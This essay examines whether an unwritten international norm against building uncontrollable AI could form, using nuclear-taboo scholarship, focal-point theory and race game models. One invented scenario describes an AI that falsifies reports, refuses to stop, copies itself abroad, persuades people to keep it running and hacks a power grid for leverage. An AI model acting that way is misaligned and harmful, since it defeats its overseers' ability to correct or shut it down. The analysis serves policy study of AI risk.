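# Can an Unwritten International Norm Against Building Uncontrollable AI Emerge?

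## What an unwritten norm against uncontrollable AI would be

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states, or other actors of a certain kind, should behave. Others disapprove of those who break it. Governments write some norms into treaties and leave others unwritten. The best-known unwritten norm is against using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, although nuclear-armed states have never accepted a general ban on their use.

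Some researchers and campaigners want comparable restraint towards uncontrollable AI, meaning AI that could defeat nearly all human attempts to correct, restrict or shut it down. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody has built one of these systems, so a norm against them would have to take hold before the first one existed, whereas nuclear restraint developed after two bombings.

### Norms, laws and taboos

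Most political scientists define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, following Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Jurkovich's *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019) breaks this into a sense of obligation, an actor who bears it and a specific act. A society has to share all three, and they have to be precise enough for people to tell who has broken the norm. Many American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody shames those who don't, so coffee drinking is only a habit. "Nobody should have to live on the streets" has moral force but doesn't name who must act, so Jurkovich classes it as a moral principle.

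"Uncontrollable AI ought not to exist" is a moral principle. It would become a norm once people agreed on who must refrain, and from what. For instance, they might agree that no company ought to build such a system and that no government ought to let a company on its territory try. Who must refrain is less obvious than with atomic bombs, which only governments have made. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so a norm among states would have to restrain them through their governments, unless the companies adopted it themselves.

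Jurkovich also distinguishes norms from acts that people praise but don't require, such as giving to charity. If people praise a laboratory for halting a dangerous project but don't blame a rival that continues, no norm required the halt.

An uncodified norm is one that no binding treaty or law sets down, though it may appear in speeches and declarations. Either a law or a norm can exist without the other. The United States ratified the convention against torture, yet in a 2016 Reuters poll that Jurkovich cites, 63 percent of Americans said torture was often or sometimes justified. With nuclear weapons, the norm came before the law. As Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) recounts, the court found no comprehensive and universal prohibition of these weapons, and a UN treaty that does prohibit them entered into force only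 in January 2021. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined it, so the norm against nuclear use remains uncodified for the only governments able to breach it.

A taboo is a strong prohibition under which people hardly consider the act, whatever its advantages. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald made the term standard for nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) cautions that the inhibition was at first much weaker than the word suggests and became taboo-like only with time. She also insists that the taboo is the belief about non-use, not the non-use itself. Decades without a nuclear strike do not by themselves show why no one launched one.

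### Restraint without a norm

A state might also hold back because it fears retaliation. If so, it should stop holding back once its opponent can no longer retaliate, whereas a norm should still bind it. Tannenwald therefore studied wars in which American leaders could have used nuclear weapons without fearing a nuclear reply. The same test would apply to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the possibility of a state attacking a rival's AI programme with cyberweapons or striking its data centres. A government that cancelled a project for fear of such an attack might restart it once it had better defences.

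States may also refrain from something because they do not want it. In a later book of the same title, Tannenwald discusses the argument of John Mueller, another political scientist, that the industrialised world was becoming less willing to fight major wars anyway. If so, a norm would explain little about why nuclear weapons went unused. Tannenwald answers that many smaller wars still took place, several of them between a nuclear power and an opponent without nuclear weapons.

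Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence make a similar argument about AI. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a government which understood the danger would have no incentive to rush ahead, because its own leaders would die too. If every government believed this, self-interest would restrain them and a norm would add little. A norm would have to restrain governments that doubt the danger or fear a rival more. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind.

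Moral and practical motives are usually mixed. A leader who avoids an act because it would anger voters has a practical motive, but the voters may be angry because they think the act is wrong. Tannenwald concludes that a record full of cost-benefit reasoning does not rule out a norm. This is fair, but it makes the norm explanation hard to refute, because a determined reader can find a norm behind almost any political risk.

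### What the norm would forbid

Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its computing infrastructure and gives it the goal of keeping services running. Engineers discover that it has falsified its reports and order it to stop. It carries on because stopping would defeat that goal. When they try to retrain it, they find that a copy is already running on rented servers abroad. They cut the power to their own data centre, but the copy persuades customers to keep supplying it with computing capacity. It has also broken into an electricity grid's control systems, so officials hesitate to attack it.

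The example is invented, but Rendall and colleagues describe each of these routes: copying itself across the internet, persuading people to leave it running, and gaining leverage by hacking critical systems. The system only needs aims that a shutdown would frustrate; it doesn't have to be conscious or hostile. Experts disagree about how likely such a system is and whether its makers would notice the problem in time. Current models already deceive people sometimes, but that alone does not make them uncontrollable, because the definition concerns whether human countermeasures still work.

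Superintelligence is a different target from uncontrollable AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which leaves open whether the system accepts correction. A system could also be mediocre at much of what people do and still escape control, if it were good enough at hacking and persuasion. Writers often merge the two. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a former nuclear disarmament official describes companies as developing a superintelligence capable of evading human oversight. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, keeps them separate. Its conditions for lifting the proposed ban include broad scientific consensus that development would proceed "safely and controllably".

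In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human help. Rendall and colleagues explain that this worries people because each generation of systems could speed up work on the next, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" might carry AI far past human ability before governments had time to react. The process could produce an uncontrollable system, but a company might also build one through ordinary research, or use recursive self-improvement for a while without losing control.

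What counts as a breach would depend on whether the norm targeted superintelligence, self-improvement or uncontrollability. Outsiders could test a system's abilities, at least roughly. They could also ask how much of a laboratory's research runs without people, although AI already helps with so much of it that "little human help" is a matter of degree. Uncontrollability is what people actually fear, but it may become apparent only when control fails. Rendall and colleagues quote the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be probable even if it is hard to conceive of. Their reply answers Fearon on the risk but does not help with the norm, because people cannot condemn a breach they are unable to recognise. Campaigners therefore have a practical reason to target superintelligence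 or self-improvement as a proxy for uncontrollability, although this would also forbid some systems that people could have controlled.

### Norms against use and norms against building

A norm against building a technology forbids making it at all, while a norm against use forbids only using it once it exists. Nuclear history contains both kinds of norm, with different results. According to Tannenwald, the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the arms race in the 1980s, even as using them was becoming steadily less acceptable. Some states told the International Court of Justice (1996) that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat. The judges instead made the answer depend on whether the particular use a state had in mind would itself be unlawful.

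Countries have also shown considerable restraint in building nuclear weapons. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, only nine countries have them, though about two dozen keep some capacity to make them. But this restraint is a poor model of an unwritten norm, because most states have promised it in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A norm against using a bomb has a chance to work because someone must decide to launch it. An uncontrollable AI system might not need anyone to make that decision. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, stresses that such systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives, unlike weapons that people direct. Miotti founded the campaign group ControlAI and writes as an advocate, but Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an academic paper, arguing that people could stop a superintelligence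 set on thwarting them only before it reached that level. On this view, building the system may already be the harm. A norm against release might suffice if a company could keep such a system physically isolated, but the system would, by definition, be able to defeat nearly all containment.

The If Anyone Builds It page cites North Korea as reassurance, since even a government that flouted international law to get the bomb has not used it. But a norm against building, rather than use, would have failed as soon as North Korea built the bomb. The world has survived that, but it might not survive someone building an uncontrollable AI.

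Another difficulty is that a company could build an uncontrollable system by accident, sincerely believing it could control it, whereas nobody launches a nuclear missile believing it to be harmless. To cover such accidents, the norm would have to prohibit some earlier act, such as training a very capable system without strong evidence that people could still correct it.

### Four signs that a norm exists

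Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, so they infer it from what people do and what they say to one another. Four signs suggest that a norm exists: actors abstain even when abstaining puts them at a disadvantage, they deny or excuse their breaches, others condemn those breaches, and planners stop considering the forbidden option.

Abstaining from something is evidence of a norm only if it would have been useful. In Tannenwald's view, a small nuclear weapon would have served the United States militarily against Iraqi troops in the desert in 1991, with few civilians nearby and no risk of a nuclear reply. For AI, the comparable evidence would be a company or government giving up a lead it could have kept.

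Excuses are evidence of a norm because people don't make them for conduct that everyone accepts. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the United States, which explained at length why it had to go on using landmines in South Korea. Without an emerging norm against the mines, it would have had nothing to explain. Jurkovich argues that only the reaction to a violation shows whether a norm exists, since people also describe optional good deeds as the right thing to do. This objection applies less to excuses, because hardly anyone apologises for not doing an optional good deed. An excuse for a breach is therefore better evidence of a norm than a justification for good conduct.

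Condemnation of a breach is the strongest sign that a norm exists, but it is also the hardest to use for AI, because the first real breach might leave little opportunity to condemn it. Observers would have to watch reactions to lesser acts, such as an announced plan to build an uncontrollable system or an experiment that came close to producing one.

The last sign of a norm is silence. Finnemore and Sikkink note that when people have fully absorbed a norm, compliance provokes no reaction. But people are also silent about options that never occurred to them. Silence is evidence of a norm when people once considered the option. Sweden and Switzerland used to assume that they would acquire nuclear weapons as simply the latest military technology, and by Tannenwald's account nobody there thinks so any more.

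For the stage between open debate and silence, Tannenwald looks at who carries the burden of proof. In 1945 the few American officials who doubted the wisdom of using the bomb carried it. Over the following decades it moved to anyone who proposed using the bomb. A norm against uncontrollable AI would show itself in a similar shift of the burden from critics, who now have to justify stopping developers, to the developers themselves.

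### Why ask about an unwritten norm

No binding international agreement forbids building an uncontrollable AI system. Campaigners have drafted a treaty against superintelligence, but Miotti, who wants one, concedes that the US government has minimal interest in international cooperation. Rendall and colleagues doubt whether states would accept the monitoring a ban might require, and they expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

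An unwritten norm needs no ratification, so it could begin with a few governments or a few hundred scientists. It might later make a treaty easier to agree on or keep. But it has no inspectors and no settled wording. Rendall and colleagues also warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Even if a norm persuaded nine developers out of ten, the tenth could still make it fail completely.

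So we need evidence on two questions. Can such a norm arise among rivals who all gain by building AI closer to the point where it can't be controlled, before any disaster has shown them where that point is? And if it did arise, would it last as breaking it became easier and more tempting?

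## How unwritten norms form: theories from international relations

Rivals who will not sign a treaty can still keep to a common limit if each can guess where the other expects it to stop. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how people guess correctly. Political scientists later asked how crossing a limit comes to draw moral disapproval, and why some norms survive breaches while others collapse. They developed these theories for wars, weapons and human rights, but much of the reasoning also applies to uncontrollable AI.

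### Tacit bargaining and focal points

Tacit coordination means that parties adjust to one another's expected behaviour without an explicit agreement. Schelling studied it by putting puzzles to a small, informal sample of people. In one, two partners had to divide $100 without communicating. Each wrote down a claim, and both got nothing if the claims came to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another, the commanders of two opposing forces each had to draw a line on a map, and their troops would clash unless the lines matched. Most people on both sides drew the line along the river. The 15 who avoided the river produced 14 different lines. A road would have served as well in principle, but the map had several and none stood out.

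The river is a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each party to expect the others to settle on it. A focal point can be unfair. In a puzzle where partners won a prize only by choosing the same letter, one partner proposed the letter that suited him best just before the organiser banned further talk. Eight of the nine people in the other partner's position chose it too, because it was the only letter anyone had proposed. Extra information can spoil a focal point. When people knew only the incomes of two taxpayers who had to share a bill, most divided it in proportion to income. When the puzzle also listed family size, spending habits and other details, most chose equal shares.

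Schelling applied this to poison gas, which the main powers kept off the battlefield in the Second World War with little negotiation. "No gas" needs no further definition, but a rule allowing some gas has to specify how much, where and in what circumstances. Governments could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer. But a government adopting one could not have counted on its enemy to guess the same rule, and a failed first attempt might have ended all restraint. For the same reason, Schelling thought it easier in the Korean War to avoid atomic weapons altogether than to agree tacitly on a maximum size.

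He also thought that governments could strengthen or weaken such a line through their behaviour. Talks about suspending nuclear tests would mark nuclear weapons as special, while using nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours would make them seem ordinary. If nuclear weapons were used in one limited war, the inhibition might be gone by the next.

Schelling's puzzles leave out the temptation to cheat. His players win only if their choices match, but real rivals may each want the other to stop at the line while they cross it themselves. He argues that belligerents may still respect a limit because, once someone breaks it, they may not find a new one in time to stop the war from widening. This makes sense when each side can see what the other is doing and hit back, but less sense for a laboratory that could cross the line in secret. Schelling considered the Korean War and the non-use of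 poison gas better evidence that tacit limits are possible than his own analysis, which mainly suggests where to look for them.

### The life cycle of a norm

Rivals can stop at a focal point without thinking that going further is wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how that moral judgement develops. In their "life cycle", a norm first emerges, then spreads rapidly in a "cascade", and finally becomes so familiar that people take it for granted. The cascade begins at a tipping point, when enough actors have adopted the norm that the rest follow quickly.

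Norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that campaign for a new standard. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who helped found what became the Red Cross after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. Commanders then treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that they could spare the wounded and their doctors and still win. Campaigners against uncontrollable AI have a harder task because they are asking governments and companies to give up something that might decide who wins.

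Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted them. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to get that far, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, when 20 states had accepted it. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Support for the ban on anti-personnel landmines grew much faster, from about 60 states in May 1997 to 124 that had backed the treaty by December.

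It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain both produced landmines, so their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 mattered more than the support of a country that had never made any. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out of the ban.

This pattern would not work for AI. A third of the UN's 193 members, or 65 governments, could condemn uncontrollable AI without affecting any laboratory likely to build it. The critical states are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. The norm also could not tolerate a large holdout. Every country that gives up landmines spares some people from injury, whatever the United States does, whereas one developer could cause the entire harm that an AI norm is meant to prevent. Finnemore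 and Sikkink also concede that they have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will. The one-third figure describes past campaigns, so it would be unwise to treat it as a target.

After the tipping point, governments adopt a norm even when few of their citizens are asking for it. Other states praise those that conform and criticise or penalise those that do not. Leaders conform partly because foreign approval helps their standing at home, and partly because they want to belong and to think well of themselves. This pressure works best on governments that are insecure about their status, and neither the US nor the Chinese government clearly fits that description.

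In the last stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm. Professional training often helps. Medical schools, for example, teach doctors to value life above all else, and doctors carry that value into the institutions where they work. Something similar could happen among AI researchers, and because they are a fairly small group who know one another's work, a norm might take hold among them sooner than among governments. But unlike doctors, AI researchers have no licence to practise that they could lose for breaking the rules.

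Many norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument by Margaret Keck and Sikkink that campaigns do best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to effect is short. Many of the activists who fought slavery and demanded votes for women also campaigned against alcohol, but that campaign had much less success abroad. Uncontrollable AI would threaten many innocent people, but the causal chain is long, experts dispute several of its links, and there are no victims to photograph. The political scientist Richard Price doubts that the nature of the harm explains much, arguing that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that remain acceptable.

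### What makes a norm strong, and how it decays

In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Jeffrey Legro proposed measuring a norm's strength by its specificity, durability and concordance. Specificity is how clearly the rule defines what it forbids. Durability is how long the rule has lasted and how well it has withstood challenges. Concordance is how widely governments accept it in their diplomacy and agreements. A new norm has no durability, so a norm against building uncontrollable AI would need a very clear rule and very wide acceptance to compensate.

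Legro compared countries' conduct in the Second World War with the pre-war rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and poison gas. He found that the culture of each country's military organisations explained its conduct better than the strength of the rules did. The submarine rule was clear and widely accepted, yet navies soon abandoned it. If AI companies are similar, their internal habits may matter more than what governments declare.

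Norms also decay. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) argues that whether open argument about a norm signals decay depends on what people are arguing about, though such argument is often taken as the first symptom. In 2005, UN members agreed that every state must protect its population from genocide and similar crimes, and that other states should step in if it fails. Governments have since disagreed about whether and how this applied to Darfur, Libya and Syria, but hardly any of them denied the responsibility itself. In contrast, the International Whaling Commission passed a moratorium in 1982, and commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade, but the dispute then moved from how to apply the ban to whether there should be one. In 2019, Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling.

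*International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later book by the same two scholars and several colleagues, supports the distinction with six cases, including torture and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers rejected their core claims, but held up when challengers disputed only how they applied, unless the dispute became permanent.

An AI company that says "superintelligence is worth the risk" is rejecting the norm, while one that says "our system is controllable" accepts the norm but denies that it applies. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would expect the second kind of argument to be fairly healthy, because it helps to clarify the rule. This is less reassuring for AI, because a developer that is wrong about its own system could destroy what the norm protects while sincerely endorsing it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's work also gives some support to a flat prohibition,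 since precise prohibitions cause fewer disputes over application than vague duties to act.

However, precision can also make a norm more likely to die. Six case studies in *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) suggest that when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders and the wider context is changing, a precise norm dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm facing stronger challengers in a stable context survives in a narrower form. AI is changing fast and the potential challengers are powerful, so a rule precise enough for Schelling and Legro might soon be obsolete.

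Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think that reports of dead norms are usually wrong. They re-examine the norms on mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare, torture and declarations of war, and argue that states modified or replaced them instead of discarding them. In their view, norms can survive even widespread violation because each is embedded in a larger set of rules and values. This may be right, but survival is the wrong measure of success for a norm against uncontrollable AI. The norm against torture is still worth having after many violations, whereas a norm against uncontrollable AI might not survive its first serious violation, and it would be unwise to plan on it surviving. Resilience would help mainly with smaller breaches, such as a company skipping a safety test.

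### Do norms only record interests?

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner doubt that unwritten rules have much effect. In *A Theory of Customary International Law*, they studied rules that states are supposed to follow out of legal obligation without having signed a treaty, covering neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the seizure of ships in wartime and jurisdiction at sea. They found that most of these supposed rules reflected only a coincidence of interest, in which states behaved alike because it suited each of them. The rest came from strong states coercing weak ones, or from pairs of states in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by cheating on any one occasion but both do better over time if neither does.

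If they are right, an apparent norm against building uncontrollable AI would last only as long as the interests or the balance of power supporting it.

Some of their critics reply that the argument wrongly treats law and self-interest as alternatives, because a rule can change a state's interests, for instance by making a breach damage its reputation. Constructivists, who study how ideas and identities shape what states want, go further. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) points out that the nuclear taboo developed partly against the wishes of the most powerful state, the United States, which wanted to remain free to rely on nuclear weapons and opposed attempts to ban their use. Pressure for the taboo came from a grassroots movement, the United Nations and countries without the bomb. The stalemate between the superpowers, which a realist would expect to explain the taboo, became a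 factor only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed.

This is good evidence that the taboo did not simply serve American interests. It is weaker evidence against explaining the taboo by interests in general, because countries without nuclear weapons had an obvious interest in nobody using them. Still, it shows that weaker states and campaigners can advance a norm while a leading power resists. They had time, and their norm was against using nuclear weapons, so the United States could resist it for years without breaking it.

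Tannenwald also disputes the idea that focal points already exist for rivals to find. In the 1950s many American leaders expected tactical nuclear weapons to become conventional, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles considered this inevitable. People had to create the line between nuclear and other weapons and defend it as engineers designed smaller bombs that blurred it. Schelling partly agrees, since he thought words and actions could strengthen or weaken a line. A candidate line for AI that looks weak today might therefore become stronger if enough people treated it as important.

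### Candidate lines for AI

Schelling proposed testing whether a limit is a natural focal point by asking several people to separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons, in any form they like, and giving them a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that they would converge on simple, all-or-nothing limits. Officials in Washington and Beijing could try the same exercise with limits on AI. A good candidate would have to be all-or-nothing, and both sides would have to interpret it the same way.

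"No superintelligence" is as simple as "no gas" and would probably be a popular answer, but the word "superintelligence" covers a range of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues define it using the phrases "vastly better" and "nearly all", which are both matters of degree. A system might far exceed human mathematicians and still be poor at running a shop. Two rivals could endorse the same ban and then disagree about every system that came near the threshold, each insisting that its own fell short. Gas did not have this problem, since soldiers could tell whether a shell contained it.

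A ban on unsupervised recursive self-improvement is even harder to state as "none", because the rule would have to specify how much supervision is enough, which is the "some gas" problem again. Requiring a person to approve each new training run would bring the rule closer to all-or-nothing, but the approval could become a formality, and a rival government could not know whether that person understood what they were approving.

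The clearest candidate is "no self-replication outside human control", because a system either has or hasn't copied itself onto computers without permission. Schelling remarked that in the stand-off between China and Taiwan all movement was a matter of degree except at the water's edge, and the boundary of a company's own machines is a similar line. Rivals would still have to settle some details, such as whether replication counts if a hacker told the system to copy itself. The larger problem is that a norm has to bind people, but replication is something the AI system does. If the rule forbids companies to let replication happen, a breach may be discovered too late. A rule against building any system capable of replication would lose the clear line, because capability depends on how well defended the target computers are. The norm also doesn't cover systems that escape control in other ways.

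The rule "No system that people cannot shut down" is direct about the danger and easy to understand. It is less absolute than it sounds, because shutting a system down can be possible but disastrous, as when a power grid depends on it. Rivals might also interpret the rule differently, because armed forces want systems that the enemy cannot shut down. The rule would have to specify that a system's own operators must be able to stop it. Even then, every developer could claim to comply until an attempted shutdown failed.

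A limit on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Compute is a matter of degree, and no particular number marks a natural boundary. Round numbers can still attract agreement, as Schelling noticed in ordinary bargaining, but laws already use two different ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models are high-risk enough for extra duties above 10²⁵ operations, while California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Two engineers could interpret such a limit in nearly the same way if they first agreed on what to count. But Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to improve until much less computing power is needed, and Panke and Petersohn would expect a rule this precise to collapse as circumstances change.

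None of the five works as well as "no gas". Self-replication has the sharpest boundary, while the off switch is the easiest to explain and has the strongest moral appeal. A norm might combine them, with the inability to shut a system down as the stated wrong and some narrower act as the sign of a breach. Campaigners would also benefit from agreeing on one wording, because a single proposal could win by default in Schelling's puzzles, and competing proposals would remove that advantage.

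### What such a norm would need

Theory cannot show how likely a norm against uncontrollable AI is to emerge. Finnemore and Sikkink drew mostly on campaigns that succeeded, which probably makes norms look easier to establish than they are. Most of the cases in this literature also concern things that people had already done and seen, such as gassing soldiers or hunting whales. No theory specifies how much each factor matters, so we cannot say whether strong fear of the harm would make up for an unclear boundary between what is allowed and what is forbidden. For that we need evidence from experiments and history.

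The theories do suggest six conditions that would make such a norm more likely to form and to last:

1. **A clear line.** Rivals who have not negotiated must be able to identify the same limit, and it should be a flat "none" that does not depend on amounts.
2. **Visible breaches.** Others can condemn or answer a violation only if they learn of it, and for AI they would have to learn of it before the system was beyond control.
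3. **Shared belief in the harm.** The leading developers and their governments must think the danger is real. It is not enough for the public or the rest of the world to think so.
4. **A small gain from cheating.** If a secret breach promises a decisive advantage, a focal point will not hold by itself.
5. **Support from the leading powers.** The United States and China would both have to accept the norm eventually, even if campaigners and smaller states started it.
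6. **A cost to violators.** Governments, companies or colleagues must be willing to punish a breach, through sanctions, lost business or damage to a career, and would-be violators must expect them to do it.

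## When abstaining serves a state's interest: game models

Game theorists try to work out how small the gain from cheating and how likely a disaster must be for a state to do better by abstaining. In their models, each side chooses an action, and its payoff depends on both sides' choices.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). Each side does better by building, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built than that both did. Building wins a prize if the rival abstains and avoids defeat if the rival builds. Promises to abstain are worthless, because each side would break its promise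 even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side wants to abstain if the other abstains and to build if the other builds. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable, since neither side gains by changing course alone, but both sides prefer mutual restraint.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds two different games in nuclear history, one in building bombs and the other in launching them. Suppose that a bomb costs 1 to build and lets its owner take 2 from a rival without one. Each state should then build, whatever the other does. But whether a state should launch depends on what it expects from its rival. If the rival would have held back, a state that attacks loses 2 to retaliation, while one that refrains loses nothing. If the rival is about to strike anyway, striking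 first reduces the loss from 5 to 4. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the games may explain why the norm against use could survive while the arsenals grew.

An unwritten norm is far easier to sustain in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma, where somebody has to detect breaches and punish them heavily enough to cancel the gain. That is hard without a treaty. In an assurance game, each side needs only enough confidence that the other will abstain, and a shared expectation can provide it.

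### A worked example

Suppose two states each decide whether to build an AI system that might prove uncontrollable. If both abstain, each gets 0. If one builds alone, it loses control with probability p, and everyone loses L. Otherwise it gains G. On average it gets (1 − p)G − pL, which is less than 0 when p is above G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9 percent. A state that puts the risk at 10 percent would rather abstain if the other does, even if nobody would punish it for building.

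The LessWrong essay gives the same formula. If losing control were as bad as winning is good, abstaining would make sense only when the risk of losing control exceeded 50 percent. If losing control were 99 times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would fall to 1 percent.

If the other state builds, the abstainer loses 20 when the builder succeeds and 100 when the builder loses control. With p at 10 percent, this averages −28. If the abstainer joins the race instead, each side wins half the time, and the risk changes to q, which is probably higher because both are hurrying. Racing then averages (1 − q)(10 − 20)/2 − 100q, or −5 − 95q. This is worse than −28 only if q exceeds about 24 percent, so a state that sees its rival building will keep abstaining only if joining the race would raise the risk from 10 percent to above that level.

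The table gives one state's average payoff for two sets of beliefs.

| What happens | p = 10%, q = 15% | p = 5%, q = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | −1 | 4.5 |
| It abstains while the other builds | −28 | −24 |
| Both build | −19.25 | −12.6 |

This is an assurance game at the higher risks and a prisoner's dilemma at the lower ones. At the lower risks, a state gets more from building than from abstaining whether the other state abstains (4.5 instead of 0) or builds (−12.6 instead of −24). A difference of a few percentage points in estimated risk therefore determines which game the two states are playing.

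Restraint is fragile just above the 9 percent threshold. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if one state builds (p) and 15 percent if both do (q). A state that abstains while its rival races ends up 8.75 worse off than if it had also raced, whereas racing against a rival that abstains leaves it only 1 worse off than abstaining. It should therefore abstain only if it is about 90 percent sure that its rival will. If the risks were 20 and 30 percent, 17 percent confidence would be enough. A worse payoff for losing the race would not change the threshold, because the formula for the threshold does not include that payoff, but it would raise the confidence needed. If the loser's payoff were -40 instead of -20, a state facing the original risks would have to be 95 percent sure.

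A norm could also change the payoffs. At a 5 percent risk, building alone is worth 4.5, so any penalty larger than that would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The penalty could even be the leaders' own guilt. Sanctions might not be enough, because a state that had just acquired a controllable superintelligence might be able to ignore them. An earlier penalty, such as engineers refusing to join the project, would be more dependable.

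### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

In one model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions and, if it wins, does so safely. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, both states face a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The 15 percent is a rough judgement based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10 percent or more.

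Four other quantities affect the outcome. The first is how far ahead the leading state is. The second is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser of a race that ends safely does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The third is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, which makes the result of the race less predictable. The fourth and most important is C, the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

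Consider two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82 percent of the time. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give three results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race. The authors call this world "Preemption".
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, which they call "Trust".
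- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call "Safe Harmony".

Pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners is less sure of winning.

In their fourth world, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both sides made the same choice, it would join a mutual pause whatever the value of C, but the laggard would join only if C were above about 3.6. A norm might therefore appeal first to the country that is ahead, and the country behind might suspect the leader of trying to protect its position.

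A threshold of 1.6 is low. States should cooperate even if the harm from losing control is not much greater than the benefit of winning. The threshold is low because the model assumes that one side still builds superintelligence safely after a mutual pause, and equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance of being that side. This would suit a norm against uncontrollable AI, which permits systems that people can control, but only if pausing makes superintelligence controllable. If restraint meant that nobody built it and both sides got nothing, a 15 percent risk would deter a state only when C was above about 5.7.

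Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly fear losing control, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence about C, because a government gives up little by signing a declaration and because C is measured relative to the value of winning. If leaders have come to expect a larger prize as well as a worse disaster, C may not have risen.

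### Earlier models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first formal model of an AI race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it, several teams compete to build transformative AI, and each can give up some safety to improve its chance of winning. When one team does so, its rivals have a reason to do the same. The model compares teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. According to Roussel and colleagues, it shows that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely.

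This result weakens the hope that openness will support a norm. But the 2016 model assumes that a catastrophe is no worse than total defeat, and that teams can choose how carefully to race but cannot agree to stop. Roussel and colleagues found that an assurance game is possible partly because they dropped both assumptions, so the 2016 result should not count heavily against a norm.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that splitting the industry among more firms moves its resources towards speed. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argued that the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, they should fear a race, because it could start a war between great powers or end in a loss of control. Katzke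 and Futerman concluded that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game.

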